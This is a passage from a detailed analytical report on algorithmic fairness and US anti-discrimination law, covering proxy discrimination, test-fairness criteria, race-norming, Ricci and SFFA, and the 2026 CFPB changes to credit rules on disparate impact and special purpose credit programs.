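This is true in the first town but not in the second, so the lender in the second town passes the test, although it refuses exactly the same share of B as in the first. The test makes sense because a ban on using group membership would achieve little if a lender could use a feature that works only by revealing it. But real postcodes also carry information about wealth and income, so they would usually pass.

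Hellman has proposed that a feature is a proxy for a group if it picks out the people it does because of past injustice against that group. If landlords and banks once kept members of B out of the west, the address is a proxy in both towns. If B's grandparents settled in the east to be near the docks, it may not be a proxy in either. This test fits the common view that American postcodes are suspect because of housing segregation. It also covers many other features, since past discrimination has affected incomes and savings too. A lender that had to avoid all of them would have little left to predict with, so the test is better used to decide which features need scrutiny than which to forbid.

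People also call a feature a proxy when somebody uses it deliberately to reach the group. By this standard, address is a proxy when a lender lowers the cutoff for eastern addresses in order to approve more of B, as some training methods in effect do. Starr and Hellman have both argued that institutions may use neutral features to reduce racial disparities, while others disagree. Lowering the cutoff through addresses seems morally equivalent to lowering it for B directly. If both are acceptable, using addresses only makes the policy less accurate.

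The tests serve different purposes, and a lender or regulator may need more than one of them. The information value test helps find features that merely reveal the group, and the intention test helps find evasion. Neither explains what is troubling about the second town if injustice put B there, and the historical test is better for that.

### Whether race and sex can be separated from their correlates

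These tests assume that a person's group is separate from their address. Many statistical tests of discrimination make a similar assumption. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) states the usual causal question as whether someone would have been treated better if their race alone had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this question rests on a mistake about what race and sex are.

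Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with more applicants per place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with two equations, where S is sex, D is the department and A is now admission:

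D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Sex affects admission directly and through the applicant's choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, which Pearl identifies with intentional discrimination, one changes the applicant's sex while holding the department fixed. This works only if changing the equation for department choice would leave the equation for admission the same, and vice versa, an assumption known as modularity.

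Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that modularity holds for sex, which they compare to being Catholic. A diagram could show Catholicism as a cause of attending Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. If modularity held, all Catholics could switch from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing Catholicism or its other effects. That is absurd, because these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, even though an individual Catholic can skip Mass.

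In their view, being a man or a woman in a given society likewise consists partly of social patterns, such as who is expected to study mathematics. A model that rewards mathematics degrees therefore takes account of sex even if it has no information about anyone's sex. The critics' objection to matched pairs then also applies to the same-score complaint, because a Black applicant and a white applicant with equal incomes may differ in more than race.

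The argument shows that a blind rule is not automatically neutral, but it does not show which rules are wrong. If every correlate of sex were part of sex, using nearly any useful hiring criterion would count as deciding by sex, including many criteria that nobody objects to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a moral debate has to follow. They want people to first state which social patterns make up a group, and then argue about which of those patterns an institution may act on.

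Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests of discrimination do not require changing anyone's race, even hypothetically. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under names associated with Black or white applicants, and the name affected how many employers called back. They changed only a signal of race. The result is evidence of racial discrimination because employers take the name to indicate race, and this holds even if race is a social construction.

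Weinberger agrees that the choice of signal requires some view of what race is and what discrimination is. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues that any such test also needs a theory of fair treatment. The lending example supports this. Identical applications from A and B would reveal different cutoffs both at the lender that demands more from B and at the one that demands less. The test would show that each lender uses group membership, but not whether either is wrong to do so.

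Weinberger also says that indirect proxies, as in redlining, are harder cases. In the second town, an auditor could send the lender two copies of the same application, one with a western address and one with an eastern address. The lender would approve only the western one, which would prove that the address matters. To decide whether it matters as a proxy for the group, the auditor would still have to choose among the tests and find out why most of B lives in the east.

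## Employment tests and the Constitution in the United States

Most of the group-specific cutoffs described so far come from hypothetical examples about lenders and judges, but in the 1980s the US Employment Service, the federal agency that helps states match people with jobs, ranked applicants' test scores within their racial groups. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Its defenders and critics both drew on an older argument among psychologists about what makes a test fair.

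### The testing debate of 1968 to 1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring, and people soon asked whether employment and college entrance tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the answers psychologists gave, several of which computer scientists later reinvented.

| Proposed by | A test, or its use, is fair if |
|---|---|
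| Cleary, 1968 | the same score predicts the same performance in every group |
| Thorndike, 1971 | the number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same in every group |
| Darlington, 1971 (one of four definitions) | scores are unrelated to group among people who would perform equally well |
| Cole, 1973 | the same share of those who would succeed is selected in every group |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | selection yields the most expected benefit, counting any social value of reducing disadvantage |

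Cleary's criterion resembles the looser kind of calibration, and Cole's is now called equal opportunity. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges, identifying some of the Black students from class photographs, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

Thorndike and others objected that a test can meet Cleary's standard and still make different kinds of mistakes in groups with different base rates. The worked example shows how much the criteria differ. Its score meets Cleary's standard, and a lender that applies only that standard will use one cutoff for both groups. Suppose the lender keeps approving 700 members of group A and changes only group B's cutoff to meet the other criteria.

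| Criterion | Members of B approved | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, with one cutoff | 400 | 0 |
| Thorndike | 611 | 105 |
| Cole | 677 | 139 |
| Equal approval rates | 700 | 150 |

Thorndike's criterion requires the ratio of people approved to people who would repay to be the same in both groups. The lender approves 700 people in A, where 825 would repay, so it must approve 611 in B, where 720 would repay. The people approved need not be the ones who would repay.

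Darlington used correlations to show how the criteria conflict. Let g be the correlation between group and job performance, and v the correlation between test score and performance. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of g/v between group and test score, Thorndike's requires g, Darlington's own requires g × v, and equal average scores require zero. If g is 0.2 and v is 0.5, the required correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. When a test is less accurate, Cleary's criterion allows scores to differ more between groups, while Darlington's requires them to differ less. Thorndike's falls between the two, though Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

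Petersen and Novick concluded in 1976 that rules based on group parity could themselves authorize discrimination, and that institutions should decide openly how much they value reducing disadvantage. Research on numerical definitions of test fairness then nearly stopped. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test is fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the field had accumulated competing definitions without a way to choose among them.

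### One raw score, several percentiles

The Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test of cognitive, perceptual and motor skills, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants scored about half a standard deviation below them. In the early 1980s, the agency began converting each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other"), with separate tables for five families of jobs. It then referred applicants in order of percentile.

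The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* shows what happened to a raw score of 300.

| Type of job | Black applicant | Latino applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists, cabinetmakers, toolmakers | 79 | 62 | 39 |
| Accountants, nurses, engineers, editors | 87 | 74 | 47 |
| Helpers in agriculture and manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |

In effect, each group had its own cutoff. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a percentile score of 70. More than 30 states scored the test this way. Employers saw the percentile score but not the applicant's group, and applicants did not know that the agency had compared them only with their own group.

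In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the government was imposing racial preferences even where an employer had never discriminated. The courts had not settled the matter. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, a federal appeals court in 1980 approved adding 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam because the written part had underpredicted their job performance, a predictive use of race. Three years later the same court accepted a corrective use, allowing racial score adjustments simply because the exam had an adverse racial impact. In 1987 another appeals court rejected a police department's attempt to reweight its tests after the results were in.

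### The argument from prediction error

The Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system while a National Academy of Sciences panel studied it. *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of the panel's 1989 report, found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The test was not biased against Black applicants in Cleary's sense, and if anything slightly overpredicted their performance. The panel nevertheless recommended keeping score adjustments.

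It illustrated its reasoning with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the test and received ratings from their supervisors.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 |

Among those who passed, 13 per cent of the white carpenters and 38 per cent of the Black carpenters were poor workers, so the test favoured Black carpenters by Cleary's standard. But it would have excluded 15 per cent of the good white carpenters and half of the good Black ones. The panel thought it unfair for a weak test to exclude a larger share of good workers from groups that had already suffered discrimination.

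The size of the adjustment follows from how weak the test is. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores, in standard deviations, and r the correlation between score and performance. If one prediction line fits both groups, the expected gap in performance is only r × m, and that gap accounts for only r² × m of the difference in test scores. Among people who would do the job equally well, the remaining difference is

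m − r²m = (1 − r²)m

When r is 0.3 and m is 1, the adjustment for prediction error is 0.91 standard deviations, which removes almost as much of the gap as ranking people within groups does. If the test predicted perfectly, the adjustment would be zero.

The National Academies panel also estimated how much adjusting scores would reduce the test's accuracy. In one scenario, employers see the top 20 per cent of majority applicants. They would see only 4 per cent of minority applicants under raw scores, 19 per cent after adjusting for prediction error and 20 per cent under within-group ranking. Either adjustment would lower the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The panel considered this loss trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three, but more serious for one with 10 or 20 candidates per job. The loss would be about twice as large if the test overpredicted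 Black workers' performance.

The panel criticised the secrecy. It proposed telling employers both the applicant's percentile within a named group and the applicant's chance of being an above-average worker. It also asked the government to study a plan to refer everyone who qualified under either raw or adjusted scores. In its example, an employer asking for four candidates would get six. No white applicant would lose a referral, although some might lose a job to the extra candidates.

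In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, Gottfredson (1994) objected that imperfect prediction hurts low scorers of every race, but the remedy raised the scores of all Black and Hispanic applicants and no one else. Because agencies refer the highest scorers first, the remedy would mostly help higher-scoring Black and Hispanic applicants, not the able workers with low scores whom the panel used to justify it. In a simulation, Gottfredson also adjusted the carpenters' scores until good workers of both races passed at about the same rate. Of the 31 Black carpenters who passed, 17 were poor workers.

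The simulation shows that equalizing true positive rates has a real drawback when base rates differ this much, although 45 carpenters and an arbitrary line between good and poor workers are a weak basis for a general estimate. Gottfredson is also right that the panel went too far in calling its grounds for adjustment scientific. The arithmetic shows which group has more of its good workers rejected, but whether an agency should respond by changing scores is a moral and political question, as Petersen and Novick had recognized.

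### What Congress banned

According to Gottfredson, the panel's idea of fairness entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990. When the public learned of it, the sponsors of the next bill, who were trying to show that their bill did not require quotas, agreed to ban score adjustments.

The ban is now in Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act (*42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2*). When selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions, nobody covered by the law may adjust scores on an employment-related test, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Age is not on the list. As worded, the ban applies whether an adjustment helps or hurts a group, and whether it is meant for prediction or correction. It therefore appears to rule out both the 250-point adjustment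 of 1980 and the Employment Service's percentiles.

The same 1991 act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A test that excludes more of one group is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses an alternative that serves its needs with less disparate impact. Under another provision, Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. An employer may therefore have to replace a test that fails these requirements, and cannot instead keep it and set a different passing mark for each group.

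### Ricci and the timing of a correction

New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 58 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 per cent of Black and 20 per cent of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were all white. After a bitter public debate, the city discarded the results of the lieutenant and captain exams, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued for disparate treatment.

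In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. An employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A gap in pass rates, however large, is not enough, because the test may be job-related and there may be no equally good alternative. New Haven's consultants had analysed the jobs in detail, and the Court found no strong evidence against the exams.

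The city suggested two ways it might have kept the exams, both of which would have applied to everyone. Counting the oral part for 70 per cent of the score instead of 40 would have brought three Black candidates into consideration. Rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal numbers as ties would have brought in four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate. The Court said that rounding the scores after seeing them, to bring in more minority candidates, would have violated the 1991 ban, and that changing the weights might well have done so.

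But the Court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The timing matters because candidates had studied for months under announced rules. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had spent more than $1,000 buying materials and paying a neighbour to record them.

In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, which covers private and public employers with at least 15 employees, as well as employment agencies and unions. The Court did not decide what the Constitution allows. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the disparate impact rules might violate equal protection, because they push employers to design their practices with racial results in mind. In his view, designing a practice to reach a racial target was still intentional discrimination, "just one step up the chain".

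### Students for Fair Admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which considered race when choosing students. The constitutional law textbook *American Constitutionalism* reports the votes as six to two and six to three, respectively. The Court applied strict scrutiny, which allows the use of race only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. It found the universities' educational goals too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that race counted against some applicants, that the programmes relied on stereotypes, and that they had no clear end. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it treats this as evidence about that individual.

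The ruling binds public bodies through the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, and private institutions that receive federal money through Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It does not directly govern private employers that receive no such money. But Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Title VII uses much the same words as Title VI.

A court that detained defendants whose risk scores exceeded race-specific cutoffs would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and so would a public lender that lowered group B's cutoff because of race. Wanting equal rates would almost certainly not be enough to justify either policy. Courts review distinctions by sex somewhat less strictly, so a sex-specific risk score would be easier to justify.

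The case is different when an employer chooses between two hiring models that predict performance equally well and do not use race. Before anyone applies, it picks the one with the smaller racial gap in past data, and it then scores every applicant by the same rule. No applicant's result would change if they belonged to another race. *Ricci*'s remarks on test design support this choice, and *Students for Fair Admissions* did not forbid it. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that let a selective Virginia high school adopt race-neutral admissions rules, although opponents said the school had chosen them to change its racial make-up. That refusal set no precedent, so Scalia's question remains open.

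Machine learning also blurs the distinction in *Ricci* between designing a test and rejecting its results. A firm may retrain its model every month using the latest applicants' results. The new model counts as design for the next applicants, but it is also a response to a racial gap among the last ones. The firm probably faces less legal risk if it leaves past decisions alone and doesn't announce criteria that it may soon change.

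### Whether group-aware design is disparate treatment

Lipton and colleagues criticised models that use group membership in training but not in making decisions. Such models are hard to classify under this distinction. Lipton and colleagues accept that this kind of training resembles designing a test in advance, which *Ricci* allows. But their simulated hiring model rewarded long hair, so it in effect treated a sign of sex as a qualification.

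Legal scholars disagree about how much group-aware design the law permits. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman argues that the law restricts designers less than many of them assume. She says that using race to decide which other facts are good evidence about a person need not amount to treating people differently because of race. Suppose gaps in employment predict poor performance among men but not among women, who more often take time off to care for children. A model could then ignore the gaps for women. Hellman's argument is plausible as a general account of discrimination, but a man and a woman with identical records would get different scores. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 ban if the model counts as an employment-related test.

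Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes removing unfairness from granting a preference. Designers make many choices about data, target and method, and no applicant is entitled to the model that a less careful designer would have built. For example, a designer who finds that supervisors' ratings are biased and predicts sales instead has considered race without favouring anyone by race. Kim therefore rejects the assumption that every race-aware step needs the special justification courts demand for affirmative action. This argument is stronger for improvements to data and targets than for a model that gives up accuracy solely to bring selection rates closer together.

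Jason Bent goes further in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), arguing that some models trained to meet a fairness constraint should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on score adjustment. The ban's wording arguably supports him, because a constraint applied during training leaves no earlier score to adjust. A court might still find that the constraint has the same purpose as an adjustment, especially if the model worked by guessing each applicant's group.

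Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more pessimistic about the Constitution. Their *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) warned that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and that the university cases made it hard to defend giving race a fixed numerical weight. The 2023 decision made that warning more persuasive. They saw a better basis in cases on government contracts, which let a public body use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible for. The correction would have to match that responsibility. A city lender with a 30-point gap in approval rates would need evidence of how much of the gap its own past discrimination caused, and could not correct the part due to schools or other employers.

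Under current case law, employers may not set separate hiring-test cutoffs for different demographic groups, but they probably may choose in advance an equally accurate model that does not use group membership. Scholars mainly disagree about the methods between these two, and no Supreme Court decision has settled the question.

### Federal policy since 2025

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the 1965 executive order that required federal contractors to run affirmative action programmes. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact. Regulators removed disparate impact from the federal credit rules in 2026.

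The Supreme Court also made disparate treatment claims easier for members of majority groups to bring. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it unanimously held that they do not need stronger initial evidence than anyone else. Every federal court must now apply the ordinary standard when a white or male applicant claims that an employer chose a model in order to hire fewer people of that race or sex.

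An executive order can't repeal Title VII's disparate impact provisions, so applicants can still sue under them. Similar claims continue under other statutes. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 proceed collectively with a claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them because of their age. Employers can therefore be sued for leaving a gap in selection rates between groups or for how they reduce it. Evidence that their model predicts job performance at least as well as the alternatives would help them in either case.

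## Credit law in the United States and Europe

The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group applies only to employment. American lenders are subject to the older Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids most uses of sensitive attributes. The Act allows lenders to use age to predict repayment, and until July 2026 it also allowed banks to reserve certain loans for members of one race or sex. European law has similar bans, and its courts and tribunals have been stricter about using sensitive attributes for prediction.

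### What the Act forbids

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and against people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The ban covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including interest rates and credit limits as well as approvals.

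The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and revised the regulation in 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) cites a 1974 congressional hearing about a lender that gave applicants points for their race and national origin.

Race-specific cutoffs for ordinary loans break the Act whichever group they favour. The lender with noisy scores, which demanded more points from group B than from group A, would treat some applicants with the same score differently because of race. So would the lender that approves B's 70 per cent band and refuses A's. The Act forbids this whether a lender uses race to predict or to correct, and even if the first lender's statistics are right. The Act also binds private lenders, who are not subject to the Constitution's equal protection rules.

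Age is the only protected characteristic that a lender may include in a credit score, and only if the scoring system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". This means that the lender built the system from data on good and bad accounts and regularly checks that it still predicts repayment.

Even so, a lender may not count old age against an applicant in its scoring. Regulation B defines elderly applicants as those aged 62 and over, and a lender must give them at least as many points for age as it gives the age group it favours most. Suppose a lender's records would justify 10 points for applicants under 30, 30 points for those in their fifties and 20 points for those aged 62 and over. The lender may give the youngest group 10 points, but it must give the oldest at least 30. A loan officer who works without a scoring system may consider age only to assess something specific, such as whether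 an applicant will retire before repaying the loan.

Congress therefore accepted accuracy as a reason to score young borrowers lower, but not to score old ones lower. One possible defence of using age at all is that most people bear the burden of a low score for youth, and only for a time, whereas a person's race does not change as they get older.

### Less discriminatory models

A lender that leaves protected characteristics out of its score and uses one cutoff for all applicants avoids disparate treatment. But for nearly 50 years from 1977, it could face a disparate impact claim under Regulation B's "effects test". A neutral practice that burdened a protected group more could be unlawful under this test unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparate impact.

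The last part of the test gave lenders a reason to look for other models. If another model predicted repayment just as well and left a smaller gap between groups, a lender that kept its original model risked losing in court.

Suppose the lender in the worked example buys records of rent payments, and these split the 70 per cent band in each group in half. People in one half have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and people in the other have a 50 per cent chance. With the same cutoff of 80 per cent, the lender now approves 100 more people in A and 150 more in B.

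| | Old model | Model with rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 70% | 80% |
| Approved in B | 40% | 55% |
| Gap | 30 points | 25 points |
| B's rate divided by A's | 57% | 69% |
| Profit, before the cost of the records | 575 | 700 |

Here the lender would want the new model anyway. The law's requirements would be less clear if the second model narrowed the gap but earned 565 units instead of 575. The words "as well" suggest that the lender could keep the old model, while "reasonably" suggests that a trivial loss might not justify keeping it. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with advocacy groups. When that work ended in 2024, the firm and the company still disagreed about how much accuracy, if any, a lender should give up for a model with smaller racial gaps.

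Lenders can search for alternatives by dropping or replacing variables, or by training many models and comparing them. These searches often find one because several models can be almost equally accurate yet treat groups quite differently, as Höltgen and Oliver showed with census data. Some methods also train the model to narrow the gap between groups. Like group-aware training in hiring, these methods raise the question of whether designing a model with race in mind is itself disparate treatment.

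### Testing with estimated race

To measure a gap between groups, a lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Mortgage lenders must ask about race and sex so that regulators can monitor lending, but Regulation B generally forbids other lenders to ask. It makes an exception for self-tests, but a lender may not use the information it collects in one to decide on an application.

Many lenders and regulators therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses. The usual method starts with the racial mix of people who have the surname and then updates it with the applicant's neighbourhood:

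P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.4 × 6 to 0.6 × 1, or four to one, so the estimated probability is 80 per cent. The tester then gives the applicant a weight of 0.8 in the Black group and 0.2 in the white group. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

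These estimates can understate a gap between groups. In the town divided by a river, 80 per cent of A lives in the west and 80 per cent of B in the east. If the groups are the same size, a single cutoff that approves 70 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B approves 64 per cent of western applicants and 46 per cent of eastern ones. A tester who knew only the addresses would count each western applicant as 0.8 of a member of A and each eastern one as 0.2. The estimated approval rate would be 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 46 = 60.4 per cent for A and, by the same method, 49.6 per cent for B. The estimated gap would be about 11 percentage points, while the true gap is 30. Bakker and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why they found more miscalibration than a credit scoring company that inferred race from zip codes. The estimates can also overstate a gap, because a lender may treat people differently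 according to where they live.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

The CFPB published its new rule, which took effect on 21 July, on 22 April 2026. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

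The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the results of an action, as the employment law does with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". The credit law only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied solely on congressional committee reports when it added the effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law allows disparate impact claims.

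Critics of the rule point to the same reports. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cited as a guide *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The critics also argue that the Act implies some violations are unintentional, because it requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional. The CFPB replies that this requirement could refer to degrees of intent, such as the difference between malice and recklessness.

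The critics' best argument probably concerns the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgage lending also bans discrimination without mentioning effects, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB answers that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that the credit law has no such exemption. This difference is real, but it is a narrow basis for interpreting two similar bans on lending discrimination differently.

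Lower courts have mostly favoured the critics without examining the text closely. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the Act allows disparate impact claims and two more that have assumed it does. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the CFPB's view may carry little weight in court.

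The two sides also disagree about how the effects test changes lenders' behavior. The CFPB worries that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, and discourages new products that might expand credit. Opponents reply that the agency gave no examples of lenders considering protected traits this way. The search for less discriminatory models seems to be an example. It is a mild one because the lender looks at the groups' overall results, not at an applicant's race.

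Opponents also argue that intent is hard to prove when a complex model makes the decisions. A model may give weight to hundreds of features that no one chose for a racial reason. Under the new rule, a refused applicant would have to show that a person meant one of those features to stand in for race.

Because the rule covers "advantaging" a group, it also limits how lenders can correct disparities. If the lender in the river town lowers its cutoff for eastern addresses to approve more of B, it is intentionally using address as a proxy. The rule forbids this, just as it would forbid raising the cutoff to approve fewer of B. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a lender that picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. That lender intends to narrow a gap, but every variable in its model may predict repayment in its own right.

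Banks asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to test their models. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, but the rule does not forbid such tests.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers only statements, in words or images, that would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. A bank's choice of where to open branches no longer counts as discouragement, but refusing applicants because of race remains illegal wherever they live.

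### Special purpose credit programs

When Congress extended the Act in 1976, it also allowed special purpose credit programs, under which a lender can reserve credit for a group with particular needs. The Federal Reserve gave the example of a program for impoverished American Indians. The lender could turn away everyone else, but could not discriminate among American Indian applicants by sex or marital status.

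A private bank could therefore use a programme to treat applicants differently by group, which it could not do with an ordinary cutoff. In the worked example, the lender refuses 300 members of B and 200 members of A in the 70 per cent band. Before July 2026 it could have written a plan for a programme open only to members of B, set out why they needed it, and lent to those 300 while still refusing the 200 members of A.

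For-profit lenders can no longer do this. Their programmes may not use "the race, color, national origin, or sex, or any combination thereof" of an applicant in deciding who is eligible. The rule sets these limits:

| For-profit programmes | Until 20 July 2026 | From 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility by race, colour, national origin or sex | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Eligibility by religion, marital status, age or public assistance income | Allowed | Allowed only with evidence, for each borrower, that they would otherwise not get the credit because of that trait |
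| People the programme may serve | Those who would probably be refused or offered worse terms | Those who would be refused |
| Written plan | Names the group and the lending standards | Must also give evidence of need and explain why the lender would otherwise refuse the group; if eligibility depends on a protected trait, must explain why no neutral programme would work |

The limits also apply when a for-profit lender takes part in someone else's programme. Government and non-profit programmes are otherwise unchanged, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The old standards still apply to loans that banks made before 21 July.

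The CFPB reasons that a programme reserved for one group discriminates against everyone outside it, and so needs a strong justification. In its view, the only adequate justification is that people cannot get credit because of the trait the programme uses. According to a 1976 congressional report it quotes, the programmes were for consumers who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". The CFPB finds no evidence that, after 50 years of laws against discrimination, any credit market shuts people out because of race or sex. It also cites *Students for Fair Admissions* as a reason for caution, but does not decide whether the old programmes were constitutional.

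The CFPB argues that race cannot be what prevents someone from getting credit, because refusing credit by race is illegal. But Congress authorised these programmes in the same 1976 law that banned racial discrimination in lending, so it evidently did not think the ban made them unnecessary. The CFPB's argument that markets have changed since then is stronger. Whether they have changed enough is partly a question of fact, and opponents of the rule cited studies of continuing discrimination.

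Opponents also objected to the new condition for traits such as religion and marital status. To meet it, a lender would apparently have to show that it would refuse the borrower because of a protected characteristic, which would usually mean admitting that it intended to break the law. The CFPB responded that a lender seeking an exemption from the Act's central ban should have to explain why it needs one.

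The CFPB relies on a committee report to restrict special-purpose credit programmes, although it refused to let committee reports establish disparate impact. The agency argues that the statute's phrase "special social needs" is vague and gives it power to set standards, so it needs some guide to what Congress wanted. That distinction is reasonable, but the 1976 committee reports discussed the programmes under the heading "Affirmative Action Programs", which also supports opponents of the restrictions.

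These legal points reflect the dispute over whether the cause of a group difference matters. Supporters of the programmes see them as a remedy for the lasting effects of past exclusion from housing and credit. Under the CFPB's test, an applicant like Hellman's Darnell, who is poor because employers discriminated against him, does not need a race-based programme, because the lender refuses him for his income. The agency encourages lenders to base programmes on neutral factors such as income instead. It confirmed that they may target poorer areas or lower incomes as long as people of every race can apply and the criteria are not a pretext.

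However, a neutral programme reaches different people. In the worked example, approving everyone in the 70 per cent band costs the lender more than approving only B's members, and leaves much of the gap between the groups in place.

The new limits may have little effect on total lending, since the CFPB believes there were few such programmes. Supporters of the programmes say this was largely because regulators had not made clear what was legal. In 2020, the CFPB issued an advisory opinion explaining how a for-profit lender could set one up. It withdrew the opinion in June 2026, calling it "now outdated", as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports. According to Lee (2026) in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*, the agency wanted to remove wording that might confuse lenders once the new rule took effect.

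### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the effects test. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts.

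The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule, saying that its analysis of costs and benefits consists of "generalizations and assumptions", according to American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. The agency expected lenders to save money on testing and auditing their models, and acknowledged that some consumers might lose legal protection or access to credit, but it quantified few of these effects, saying that it lacked the data.

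The plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, did not hold the post lawfully (Orrick, 2026). They say the law on filling vacancies does not let the president appoint an acting director after dismissing the previous one. A court could strike down the rule on this ground without deciding what the Act means.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders have had to follow it since July. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB about disparate impact.

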